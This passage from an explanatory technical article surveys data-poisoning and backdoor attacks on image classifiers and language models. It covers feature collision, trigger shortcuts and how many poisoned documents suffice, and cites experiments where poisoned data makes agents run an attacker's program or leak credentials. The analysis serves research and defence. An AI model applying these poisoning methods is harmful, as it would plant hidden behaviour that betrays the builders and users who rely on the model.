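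This route resembles prompt injection, in which outside text contains instructions that the model follows. A backdoor trigger doesn't have to contain an instruction, because the model learned during training what to do when the trigger appears, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions could miss it. A system that reads only what its authenticated users type would block this route, unless those users paste in text from elsewhere. Restricting the model to the company's own documents helps only if outsiders can't add to them.

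### Targeted poisoning without a trigger

Targeted poisoning, described in the first section, works without changing the chosen input, so it suits the retailer who can't edit a competitor's emails. It also suits the attacker in another University of Maryland example, who wants airport security to flag an unsuspecting traveller.

Most of the work happens in the network's feature space. Before an image classifier picks a label, it turns the photograph into a list of numbers, its features, and photographs with similar features usually get the same label. Shafahi and colleagues used a method called feature collision. They started from an ordinary photograph b of, say, a dog, and a target photograph t of a fish. They then looked for a poisoned image p that looks like the dog but has nearly the same features as the fish:

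$$p = \arg\min_x \; \lVert \varphi(x) - \varphi(t) \rVert^2 + \beta \, \lVert x - b \rVert^2$$

Here φ gives the features of a photograph. The first term is small when the features of x are close to those of the fish, and the second is small when x looks like the original dog. β sets the balance between them. A reviewer sees a dog labeled "dog", but a model that learns to classify this image as a dog tends to classify the fish as a dog too.

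Shafahi and colleagues' 2018 experiments are now mainly of historical interest. They took a network that someone else had trained and retrained only its last layer, on 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish, plus one poisoned image meant to make the model misclassify a target photograph. They repeated this with 1,099 different targets, and the model misclassified the target every time. Accuracy on the test photographs fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%, so a builder would have had little reason to suspect tampering.

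These conditions strongly favoured the attacker, who knew the pretrained network's parameters. The last layer also had more adjustable weights (2,048) than training examples (1,801), so it could fit every example, including the poisoned one. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers of a different network, a single poisoned image no longer worked, because the early layers learned to distinguish it from the target. With 50 poisoned images, each containing a faint copy of the target, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time.

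Researchers have since found stronger attacks, and *MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first success with correctly labelled images against networks trained from scratch. But results depend heavily on the test. Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated feature collision under conditions close to the original and got a success rate of 92%. When they mirrored the target photograph, the rate fell to 7%. An attacker who wants the model to misclassify a particular truck may therefore need to know the exact photograph in advance, which is difficult if it has not been taken yet.

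Knowing the model also helps the attacker. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested Bullseye Polytope, an attack that surrounds the target in feature space with several poisoned images. When the builder retrained only the last layer on CIFAR-10 photographs, the attack succeeded 85% of the time if the attacker knew the pretrained network and 8.5% of the time otherwise. A supplier who provides only data often won't know the network, although many builders start from public networks that a supplier could guess.

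For networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, Schwarzschild and colleagues found success rates of 1.33% for feature collision and 26% for gradient matching. Gradient matching alters the poisoned images so that training on them moves the parameters in the direction that would make the model misclassify the target. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, report much higher gradient-matching rates of 75% to 100% without a defence, also with 500 poisoned images. Part of the difference may be that Han and colleagues let the attacker know the network's architecture, while Schwarzschild and colleagues averaged over three architectures and gave the attacker access to one.

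Even with full knowledge, the attacker can't count on success against a target of its choice. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used gradient matching to try to get each of 100 plane photographs misclassified as each of the nine other classes. They poisoned 1% of the training data and repeated every attack eight times. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks worked every time and 17.44% worked less than 40% of the time. The average was 47.28% for planes that an unpoisoned model classified consistently during training and 93.83% for those hardest for it to classify. An attacker who wants to target a particular person can't switch to an easier target, as a researcher can.

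### Access before training and at run time

The table lists what each attack requires of a data-only attacker.

| Attack | Before training | At run time |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a trigger added to a file | Alter training inputs, and often their labels | Submit a file that reaches the model nearly unchanged |
| Backdoor with an object as the trigger | Supply examples that contain the object | Put the object in view, or get someone else to |
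| Backdoor with a natural feature or topic as the trigger | Alter examples that have the feature; false labels alone may be enough | None, but the attacker can't choose when it happens |
| Backdoor with a trigger in outside text | Supply text examples that contain the trigger | Publish or send text that the model will read |
| Triggerless targeted poisoning | Alter some training inputs, knowing the target and preferably the model | None, but the target has to arrive almost exactly as expected |

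## Why does the poisoned model still classify clean inputs correctly?

In the running example, 500 of the 50,000 training labels are false, yet the model gets 93% of clean test photographs right. The reason lies mostly in what training adds up. Averaged over all the examples, the loss is

$$\bar L(\theta) = 0.99\,\bar L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + 0.01\,\bar L_{\text{poisoned}}(\theta)$$

The two averages on the right cover the 49,500 untouched photographs and the 500 poisoned ones. Training reduces the total, so if some setting of the parameters θ makes both averages small, the builder is likely to end up with such a model, which is also what the supplier wants.

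Li and colleagues describe backdoor attacks with a similar sum that uses error rates instead of losses. They add the error rate on clean inputs to the fraction of triggered inputs that don't get the attacker's answer. In attacks like *BadNets*, the weight on the second term is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones, which here is 500 / 49,500, or about 0.01.

The poisoned examples carry so little weight that they can do only limited harm to clean accuracy, whatever they look like. Suppose training always finds the classifier with the fewest errors on the dataset. The best classifier for the clean examples makes E errors on them, so it makes at most E + 500 on the whole dataset. The poisoned model makes no more errors in total than that, so it makes at most E + 500 on the clean examples. Its accuracy on them is therefore at most about one percentage point below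 the best possible. This is only a rough guide, because real training minimises a smooth loss, where one badly fitted example can count for much more than one error. With a trigger, the drop in accuracy can be even smaller, because the model can fit both the clean and the poisoned examples.

### A linear example

Suppose the model receives each photograph as just two numbers. The number u is +1 for a bird and −1 for anything else, and t is 1 if the white square is present and 0 if it isn't. The model computes the score 4u + 9t and answers "bird" when the score is positive.

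| Photograph | u | t | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, no square | +1 | 0 | +4 | Bird |
| Something else, no square | −1 | 0 | −4 | Not a bird |
| Something else, with the square | −1 | 1 | +5 | Bird |
| Bird, with the square | +1 | 1 | +13 | Bird |

Since t is 0 on every clean photograph, its weight can't affect their scores. A model that computed 4u alone would give clean inputs the same scores. Any weight above 4 on t makes the model classify a truck with a square as a "bird".

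Training raises the weight on t because this reduces the loss. A common loss for two classes is log(1 + e^−s), where s is the score, with its sign reversed if the label is "not a bird". With 4u alone, each clean photograph has a loss of 0.018 and each poisoned one a loss of 4.018, so the average over the dataset is 0.058. With 4u + 9t, the loss on each poisoned photograph drops to 0.007 and the average to 0.018, while the clean losses don't change. Each example moves the weight on t by an amount proportional to its own value of t. That value is 0 for the 49,500 clean examples, so only the 500 poisoned ones affect the weight.

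Without the square, the same false labels would conflict with the correct ones. The 500 mislabelled photographs would have u = −1 and t = 0, like the 44,500 other photographs that don't show birds. The model has to give them all the same score, and the correct labels outnumber the false ones by 89 to 1. The best weight on u is about 4.6, and the lowest possible average loss is 0.056. The model classifies all 500 as "not a bird", so clean accuracy is unharmed, but the supplier gains nothing. The model could classify those 500 as "bird" only by misclassifying the other 44,500.

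Real photographs are never quite identical, so false labels without a trigger do some damage. This is why, in Khan and Abusaqer's experiment, logistic regression lost far more clean accuracy when the wrong labels were on images without a square than when they were on images with one. Logistic regression on pixels is a linear model much like this one, with one weight per pixel. The corner pixels of a handwritten digit are nearly always black, so their weights hardly matter on clean digits.

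### Spare capacity

A neural network has to work out from the pixels whether the square is present, rather than being given t as a separate number, while also learning to recognise birds and trucks. Whether it can do both depends on how much capacity the clean task leaves over. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) turns this idea into a theorem.

They measure the leftover with a quantity called memorization capacity. Let h\* be the classifier that labels everything correctly and D the distribution that clean inputs come from. The memorization capacity is the largest number k for which there are k separate sets of inputs, X₁ to Xₖ, that the model can label in any way at all without getting clean inputs wrong. Formally, for every choice of labels b₁ to bₖ, each +1 or −1, the builder's type of model must include a classifier ĥ with

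$$\hat h(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\hat h(x) = h^*(x)\big] = 1$$

In the linear example, the photographs of non-birds with a square form such a set. The score 4u + 9t labels them "bird" and the score 4u labels them "not a bird", but both scores classify every clean photograph correctly. The capacity is therefore at least one.

The theorem shows that a backdoor attack exists if the memorization capacity, counting only sets that the attacker can produce by adding a trigger, is at least one. The attacker can then choose a trigger and a number of poisoned examples so that the trained classifier very probably gives the attacker's answer on nearly all triggered inputs. This number doesn't depend on how many clean examples the builder has. With enough clean examples, the classifier also does well on clean inputs. Manoj and Blum also prove the converse, that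 no attack can meet their conditions for success when the capacity is zero.

Both results rest on strong assumptions:

- There are only two classes, and neither makes up less than 2% of the inputs.
- The builder's type of model includes a classifier that is right on every input.
- Adding the trigger never changes an input's true label.
- Training finds a classifier with the fewest possible errors on the training data.
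- The attacker knows the distribution of the data and the correct labels.

An attacker does not always need the knowledge in the last item. Manoj and Blum show that, for linear classifiers, a trigger pointing in a random direction will probably work if the inputs have many more dimensions than the clean data uses. Most of a random direction then lies outside the few dimensions in which clean inputs vary. If the inputs have d dimensions and the clean data uses s of them, the memorization capacity is at least d − s, and a capacity of k allows k different backdoors at once.

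The proof for linear models builds the backdoor as in the example above. It takes the correct classifier and adds a feature that is always zero on clean data, with a weight large enough to outweigh the largest clean score. For the example, the proof's formula gives 4u + 8t.

Capacity can also be zero. If the clean data fills a solid region of the input space, with no unused directions, any tilt of a linear classifier's dividing plane misclassifies some clean inputs, which leaves no room for a backdoor. A more flexible model might still have room. Manoj and Blum give an example in which the clean data covers every possible input, but the model can memorise extra sets because it can draw a more complicated boundary than the task needs.

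Limiting the size of the weights can also prevent the model from fitting both the clean and the poisoned examples. Suppose every clean input scores at least 1 on the correct side of zero, and let γ be the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest clean input under the best linear classifier. If the builder caps the length of the weight vector at 1/γ, a trigger of length γ can change a score by at most (1/γ) × γ = 1, but moving an input from −1 to +1 takes a change of 2. The training loss then can't reach zero on a sufficiently poisoned dataset, though it could on clean data, so a loss that stays above zero is a sign of tampering. A large, visible trigger can still change the score by enough to avoid this limit.

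The theorem explains the linear case well, but it doesn't settle the question for the image networks used in most backdoor experiments. Manoj and Blum say in a footnote that deep learning is not automatically covered, because arguments like theirs, based on the complexity of the model class, don't explain why deep networks do well on new data. The theorem also shows only that a suitable classifier exists and that an ideal learner would find one like it. It doesn't explain why ordinary training, which takes many small steps from a random start, finds the backdoor so readily.

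### The trigger as a shortcut

Part of the reason is that triggers are easy to learn. A "shortcut" is a simple feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the builder wants the model to use. The white square is an almost ideal shortcut because it looks the same in all 500 poisoned photographs, and every photograph that has it is labelled "bird". Real birds vary in colour, pose and background, and a model needs many features to recognise them.

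Zhu and colleagues tested this by adding a second branch of just two layers to a small image network called WRN-16-1. The new branch ran from the input straight to the final classifier, and the network's prediction was the average of the two branches' predictions. They trained the network from scratch on poisoned CIFAR-10 data, using five attacks, and measured each branch separately during the early passes through the data. The two-layer branch had a higher attack success rate than the main branch and lower clean accuracy. After one pass over data poisoned with the *BadNets* attack, the two-layer branch grouped most of the poisoned images in a tight cluster, while the main branch scattered them, often near their true classes.

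They explain the difference by the number of neurons each task needs, since a few are enough to connect a fixed pattern with a label. The experiment supports this, but it shows only where the backdoor goes when the network has a simple branch, which ordinary networks lack. Zhu and colleagues plotted the features of poisoned images and found them mixed in with those of clean images in a network trained from scratch, but in a fairly separate region in a network already trained on other photographs. The sharp separation between u and t in the linear example is therefore closer to fine-tuning an existing model than to training from scratch.

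In the running example, the model learns to recognise birds, not just squares, because 5,000 of the 5,500 photographs labelled "bird" have no square. To fit those, it has to learn about beaks and feathers. The square helps only with the other 500, which have neither.

### Changes that barely affect the clean loss

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, ask which changes to a network's parameters could add a backdoor without spoiling its answers on clean inputs.

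The loss on clean data can be pictured as a landscape, where each position is a setting of the parameters and the height is the loss. A well-trained model sits at the bottom of a valley. Curvature measures how quickly the slope steepens as one moves away from the bottom. In sharp directions, where curvature is high, even a small change to the parameters makes the model noticeably worse on clean inputs. In flat directions, where curvature is low, the parameters can change a lot with little effect.

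A standard approximation puts numbers on this. If θ\* is the bottom of the valley and Δ is the change that adds the backdoor, then

$$L_{\text{clean}}(\theta^* + \Delta) \approx L_{\text{clean}}(\theta^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i \Delta_i^2$$

where Δᵢ is the part of the change that lies along direction i and λᵢ is the curvature in that direction. No term in the sum is negative at the bottom of a valley, so a large change along a sharp direction can't be cancelled by something else. If the clean loss is to rise by no more than 0.005, the parameters can move by at most 0.01 along a direction with curvature 100, but by 1 along a direction with curvature 0.01.

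In the linear example, the clean loss doesn't depend on the weight on t, so raising that weight from 0 to 9 leaves the loss unchanged. Changing the weight on u by the same amount, from 4 to −5, would make the model wrong about every clean photograph.

Keenan and colleagues reason that a backdoor using sharp directions would lower clean accuracy, and an ordinary test would probably catch it. They conclude that a backdoor that stays hidden must lie mainly in flat directions, though they don't prove this. They do prove a result about gradients. An example's gradient is the direction in parameter space that increases its loss fastest. If one input's gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and another's lies entirely in flat ones, small random changes to the parameters change the two losses in unrelated ways. They also derive a condition under which this difference would be large enough to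 tell clean from triggered inputs, and they use it to build a detector that does well on standard tests.

Even the proved part relies on approximating the bottom of the valley as a smooth bowl that curves in every direction. Real networks don't strictly satisfy this assumption, according to the paper, which presents the analysis as geometric intuition.

They checked the intuition on a network with about 12,500 parameters, small enough that they could compute all the curvatures. It classified handwritten digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. They trained it first on clean data, then on data in which 2% of the images had a faint noise pattern as the trigger. The finished network had a clean accuracy of 93.5% and an attack success rate of 97.6%.

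They then ranked all the directions from sharpest to flattest and measured how much of each gradient's squared length lay along them. For clean inputs, the 208 sharpest directions accounted for 90%. For triggered inputs, reaching 90% took 1,605 directions, nearly eight times as many. The difference between the parameters before and after poisoning also lay mostly in flatter directions.

These measurements fit the argument, though not perfectly. The 1,605 directions are only about 13% of the total, so the triggered inputs' gradients lie in flatter directions than the clean inputs' gradients but mostly avoid the very flattest. The network was also trained on poisoned data only after it had learned the clean task. A builder who trains from scratch on a supplier's dataset never has a clean model at the bottom of a valley for the backdoor to move away from. Training may end up in a different valley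 altogether, and the formula above can't describe that difference because it only covers small changes around one point. Keenan and colleagues add that larger models may have different properties and that this still needs to be checked.

### What a clean test set can't show

If two models give the same answer on every clean input, no clean test set can distinguish them. The models 4u and 4u + 9t would get identical results on 10,000 clean photographs or on ten million. A bigger test set gives a better estimate of clean accuracy, but that accuracy is the same for both models.

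*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) treats clean and triggered inputs as two distributions, each with its own average loss. A test set drawn from the clean distribution estimates only the loss on clean inputs. The usual statistical guarantees for test sets don't cover the attacker's triggered inputs, because they apply only to inputs from the same distribution as the test set.

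Small losses of clean accuracy are also hard to measure. For a model that is right 93% of the time, a test on 10,000 photographs has a margin of error of about half a percentage point. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) report in *The Eminence in Shadow* that their attack lowers clean accuracy by less than 0.5%. A builder would struggle to distinguish that loss from chance, even if they knew the clean model's true accuracy.

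A builder who takes the test set from the supplier's data is worse off. Suppose the builder sets aside a random tenth of the 50,000 photographs. About 1% of the test photographs would have the square and the false label "bird", and the backdoored model nearly always predicts that label. Its measured accuracy would be about 0.99 × 93% + 0.01 × 99% = 93.1%. A clean model would rarely predict the false label and would score about 92.1%, so a builder who kept the higher-scoring model would keep the backdoored one.

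Adding a guessed trigger to the test inputs helps only if the guess is right. Manoj and Blum give the example of a spam filter whose trigger is an invisible pixel or a special character. Someone who tested that filter on ordinary emails, or on emails with some other character added, would have no reason to suspect it.

### When clean accuracy falls

Clean accuracy suffers if clean inputs sometimes contain the trigger. In the linear example, suppose 1% of the photographs that don't show birds happen to have a white corner. Among the 44,500 untouched ones, that makes 445 photographs with the label "not a bird" and exactly the same u and t as the 500 poisoned ones. The false labels are in the majority, so the model learns to answer "bird". It then gets the same 1% wrong in the test set, which is 90 photographs, or 0.9 percentage points of accuracy. If 2% had white corners, 890 correct labels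 would outnumber the 500 false ones, and the backdoor would fail. (A real network could probably tell the supplier's square from an overexposed corner, so the conflict would be milder.)

A supplier who uses a trigger that resembles natural features therefore risks losing clean accuracy or the backdoor, but inspecting the data alone may not reveal the trigger. Keenan and colleagues compared different kinds of trigger in Gemma 2-2B, a small language model. They fine-tuned it to produce a fixed hostile sentence when the trigger was present and to answer normally otherwise. One in five training examples was poisoned. When the trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt, the model behaved normally on all the clean test prompts after 4,096 examples and gave the hostile sentence on 98% of the triggered ones.

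In another version, each prompt began with a short biography, and the trigger was that the biography described a software engineer. After 16,384 examples, four times as many, the model still produced the hostile sentence on 2% of clean prompts (only about six of 313) and failed to produce it on 3% of triggered ones. A likely cause of these errors is that some biographies of other people resemble those of software engineers, whereas a prompt either contains the tag or doesn't.

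In the same experiments, stopping training early, after 1,024 examples with the fixed tag, left Gemma giving the hostile sentence on 10% of clean prompts. It had partly learned the response but hadn't yet learned to limit it to prompts with the tag. The figure fell to 6% after 2,048 examples and to zero after 4,096. The test counts any answer other than the hostile sentence as normal, so it wouldn't detect a decline in the quality of those answers.

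By the error-counting argument at the start of this section, poisoning 1% of the training data can lower clean training accuracy by about one point at most, while poisoning 20% could lower it by as much as 25 points, since there is one poisoned example for every four clean ones. In Khan and Abusaqer's logistic-regression experiment, which poisoned 20% of the data, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point. A high poisoning rate seems to matter much less than whether the model can separate the trigger from everything else.

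Clean accuracy may depend more on the share of one class that the supplier poisons than on the share of the whole dataset. Suppose a clean-label supplier put the square on all 5,000 birds. The model would then train on no birds without the square and could misclassify every clean bird in the test set, which would lower overall accuracy by about nine points. The supplier can avoid this by leaving enough of the class untouched. Yang and colleagues left 60% of their ImageNet target class unaltered, and overall clean accuracy barely fell.

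Learning a backdoor should harm a small model's behavior on clean inputs more, because the model has less spare capacity. The language-model experiments hint at this. After 1,024 examples, the larger Llama 3.1 8B produced the hostile sentence on 2% of clean prompts, compared with 10% for Gemma. But Llama had also learned less of the backdoor, responding to 48% of triggered prompts compared with Gemma's 74%, and the two models differ in more than size. The digit network was far smaller than either, with 12,500 parameters, and still learned a working backdoor, though the paper doesn't report its accuracy before poisoning.

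A model with too little capacity may also keep its clean accuracy but fail to learn the backdoor. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, studied this by multiplying the poisoned part of the loss by a number β and gradually raising β from 0 (an unpoisoned model) to 1 (a fully poisoned one). They also varied the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps a model simple. In a two-dimensional demonstration, a strongly regularised classifier fitted the poisoned points only when β was close to 1, while a more flexible one fitted them at a low β.

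Cinà and colleagues repeated the analysis on pairs of classes, such as the digits 7 and 1 or aeroplanes and frogs, with 1,500 training images per pair. At some regularisation settings, the classifiers were highly accurate on clean images and the backdoor didn't work. The researchers explain that a model has to become considerably more complex to learn a backdoor, and strong regularisation prevents this.

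The linear example behaves the same way. A common penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is 16 for the model 4u and 97 for 4u + 9t. If the penalty is strong enough, fitting the 500 poisoned photographs lowers the loss by less than the extra weight raises the penalty. Training then leaves the weight on t smaller than the weight on u, and the model still classifies a truck with a white square as "not a bird".

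## How much data must be poisoned, and how reliably does it work?

In the running example, the supplier poisons 500 of 50,000 photographs, or 1%. Suppose the builder then adds 450,000 clean photographs from other sources, which lowers the poisoning rate to 0.1%. If the attack's success depends on the rate, the supplier would need 5,000 poisoned photographs to get back to 1%, but if it depends on the number of poisoned photographs, the original 500 are still enough.

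Whether a backdoor needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of examples matters most to a supplier who provides a small part of a large dataset. A supplier of 0.1% of the data can't plant a backdoor that needs 1%, even by poisoning everything it provides, but almost any supplier could include a few hundred poisoned examples.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Earlier work on poisoned pre-training data assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean text. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice that amount, so the training sets ranged from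 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each of the eight combinations of model size and data amount, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random, with three random seeds each, for a total of 72 models.

To measure the gibberish backdoor described in the first section, the researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so gibberish scores high. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably worse by then.

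With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 for every model size. With 100, the attack failed, so the number needed for this backdoor is between 100 and 250. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

In the main comparison, larger models also had more training data, so two effects may have cancelled out. More clean text could dilute the poison, while larger models can learn from fewer examples. The runs with half and twice the data help separate these effects because they vary only the amount of data, but they cover only a fourfold range.

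A second experiment tested a wider range of poisoning rates, from 0.1% to 5%, on one model. The researchers took Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its training and continued training it on data that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack required more poisoned examples when many fell into the same batch, perhaps because a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data.

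The linear example in the previous section suggests why clean data dilutes a backdoor so little. Clean photographs there had no effect on the weight attached to the trigger. If the builder goes through the data once, in batches of B examples with step size η, the total change in that weight is roughly

$$\Delta w \approx \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j$$

where N is the number of poisoned examples and g is the push that each one gives. The size of the dataset doesn't appear. Adding clean examples makes poisoned ones rarer in each batch, but it also adds batches in the same proportion. This is only a sketch, and it leaves out any forgetting between one poisoned example and the next. It also wouldn't apply to a builder who trains to convergence with a strong penalty on large weights. The benefit of fitting the poisoned examples then shrinks with their share of the average loss, while the penalty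 stays the same.

The number of poisoned examples also matters less for cruder attacks that aim to make the model worse overall. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) relates the decline in a model's overall quality on clean text to the poisoning rate. These attacks have to compete with the clean data, whereas backdoors mostly don't.

### Fine-tuning needs anything from tens to a thousand examples

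Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples, even as the amount of clean data varied from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. For every poisoned example, they also included a harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. A supplier copying this design would have to provide both kinds of examples unless the builder's other data already contained enough refusals.

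They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch into German. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. In the smallest dataset 50 examples are 5% of the total, and in the largest 90 examples are 0.09%. Writing n for the size of the dataset, they fitted this formula to the results:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{N}}$$

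According to the formula, a dataset of 100,000 examples needs only about five more poisoned examples than a dataset of 1,000 to reach the same success rate. The slow growth is more believable than the exact numbers. Souly and colleagues say many other formulas would fit about as well, and this one's estimate of 32 to 37 poisoned examples for 80% success is lower than the number needed in the experiments.

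*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) found a similar threshold with a different attack. The attacker could be a contractor, an annotator or a dataset provider, and had no access to training. Each poisoned example paired a harmful request and a trigger word with the one-word answer "Sure", so the dataset contained no harmful answers. Beyond about 50 such examples, the fine-tuned Llama models often followed "Sure" with a harmful answer, with success rates of up to about 80%. The threshold hardly changed between 1,000 and 10,000 training examples or between models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. GPT-3.5 also learned to say "Sure", but tended to stop after that word.

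A more complicated behaviour took many more examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a software agent to send the user's credentials to an attacker whenever the system date fell in a chosen year. In their scenario the attacker publishes the finished model, but these tests varied only the data and the random seed, so the counts are still relevant to a dataset supplier. Across 161 runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, no backdoor reached 90% success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when 750 made up 49% of the dataset. Success became common from about 1,000 examples.

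Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. Their evidence is narrower than that of Souly and colleagues, because they varied the clean data only from 795 to 3,181 examples. The share did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successfully backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. A supplier of one small slice can rely on other people's data to provide enough clean examples, but a supplier of the whole dataset has to include them itself.

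### From gibberish to harmful actions

Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents comes from a very simple backdoor, and Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have. Souly and colleagues also left open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents, and whether backdoors from pre-training survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

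Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Their attacker can only add documents to the pre-training data. The builder then uses clean data to train the model as an agent that carries out requests by running commands on the user's computer. The backdoor makes the agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker. The trigger was either a string of rare characters or any file path containing a particular company's name. Such paths could occur on that company's machines without the attacker's help.

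The poisoned data made up 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set, or 100 million tokens, about 240 times the amount in the 250 documents. With the file-path trigger, the success rate after all later training was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With the rare characters, the rates were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%.

These rates are not directly comparable with the others in this section because Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if it ran the attacker's command at least once. A rate of 92.7% on this measure is possible with an average success rate of only about 8% per attempt, and 10.5% with about 0.35%. The measure suits an attacker who needs one success among many users, but it overstates the success rate of a single attempt.

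In a single training run, the largest model still sometimes produced the harder behaviour at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%. That is 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues used to produce gibberish reliably. Producing the harder behaviour almost every time took 200 times as much. Hu and colleagues trained all three models on the same amount of data, so their experiments don't show whether the amount of poison or its share of the data was responsible. A larger model did learn more from the same poison, which fits the idea that this greater sensitivity makes up for poison being a smaller share of larger models' datasets.

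### What later clean training removes

Training on clean data after the poison can weaken a backdoor, though how much varies widely. When Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the language-switching backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data. In fine-tuning, when all the poisoned examples came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero.

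They also trained the models directly against the backdoor's behaviour, using German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it to almost zero in Pythia. The examples didn't contain the trigger, but the researchers chose them knowing that the backdoor produced German, and a builder who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't choose examples as well.

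The backdoors in the study by Hu and colleagues lasted much better. In the largest model, the file-path trigger's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of clean post-training, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. That training included general instructions, safety examples and command-line tasks, but nothing aimed at the attacker's command. Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if describing how the software should behave, mostly worked better than imitation conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger.

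### A small share of the whole, a larger share of the slice

For a supplier, the relevant share is often the share of its own slice. Suppose the builder collects 260 billion tokens from 1,000 suppliers of equal size, so that each provides 260 million. One of them includes the 420,000 poisoned tokens:

$$\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\% \qquad\qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.16\%$$

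If all documents are as long as the poisoned ones, about 1,680 tokens, the slice contains roughly 155,000 documents, 250 of them poisoned. A reviewer who reads 1,000 random documents from the whole collection has about a 0.16% chance of seeing a poisoned one. Reading 1,000 from the tampered slice instead raises the chance to about 80%. For a 95% chance, the reviewer must read about 1,850 documents from the slice or 1.85 million from the whole collection.

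Reviewing each supplier's slice separately saves work only when the builder trusts most of its suppliers and has reason to suspect a few. Checking 1,850 documents from each of the 1,000 suppliers still means reading 1.85 million documents.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises a poisoned document on sight. That is reasonable for a page that turns into gibberish, but much less so for Hu and colleagues' prose documents, one of which looked like a programmer's note about a routine repair.

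Poison is easier to find in a smaller slice. In a slice of 2.6 million tokens, the same poison would make up 16% of the data, and a sample of 20 documents would probably include some. Poison is also easier to find when the backdoor requires more of it. If a supplier provided 0.1% of the training set and wanted to match the main experiments of Hu and colleagues, all the data they supplied would have to be poison.

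### Choices the supplier can't make

Even with enough poisoned data, an attack may fail if the builder trains the model differently from what the supplier expected. Schwarzschild and colleagues showed this in 2020 for four attacks on image classifiers, all of which left the poisoned images correctly labelled. They reproduced each attack under conditions close to the original, then changed one part of the set-up at a time, running 100 trials for each result.

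Two of the attacks, feature collision and convex polytope, target a single photograph. Convex polytope works much like Bullseye Polytope. The other two attacks are the hidden trigger backdoor and the clean-label backdoor. The clean-label backdoor distorts images to make them harder to recognise, then adds a patch.

| Attack | Original conditions | Random crops and flips, SGD optimiser | ResNet-18 network | Network the attacker didn't design for |
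|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 51% | 4% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 12% | 88% (already used) | 16% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 1% | 80% | 86% (already the case) |
| Hidden trigger backdoor | 69% | 11% | 18% | 2% |

The original tests of feature collision and convex polytope used the Adam optimiser rather than stochastic gradient descent (SGD), another common optimiser. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that SGD makes models significantly harder to poison, but their figures support this for only one of the two attacks. When they added augmentation and kept Adam, feature collision succeeded 42% of the time and convex polytope 37%. When they also switched to SGD, feature collision rose to 51% and convex polytope fell to 12% (the paper's main text gives 19%). The random crops and flips therefore seem to account for most of the drop in feature collision's success. The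 two backdoor attacks had used SGD from the start, so their success rates fell because of the crops and flips or the accompanying rescaling of pixel values.

The test of dataset size kept the poisoning rate at 1% while the dataset grew from 500 images (5 poisoned) to 50,000 (500 poisoned). The clean-label backdoor's success rate was 6% at the smallest size and 4% with 200 poisoned images, but 92% with 500. The convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 100% to 26% as the dataset grew. It is therefore hard to predict whether an attack will work from a 1% poisoning rate alone.

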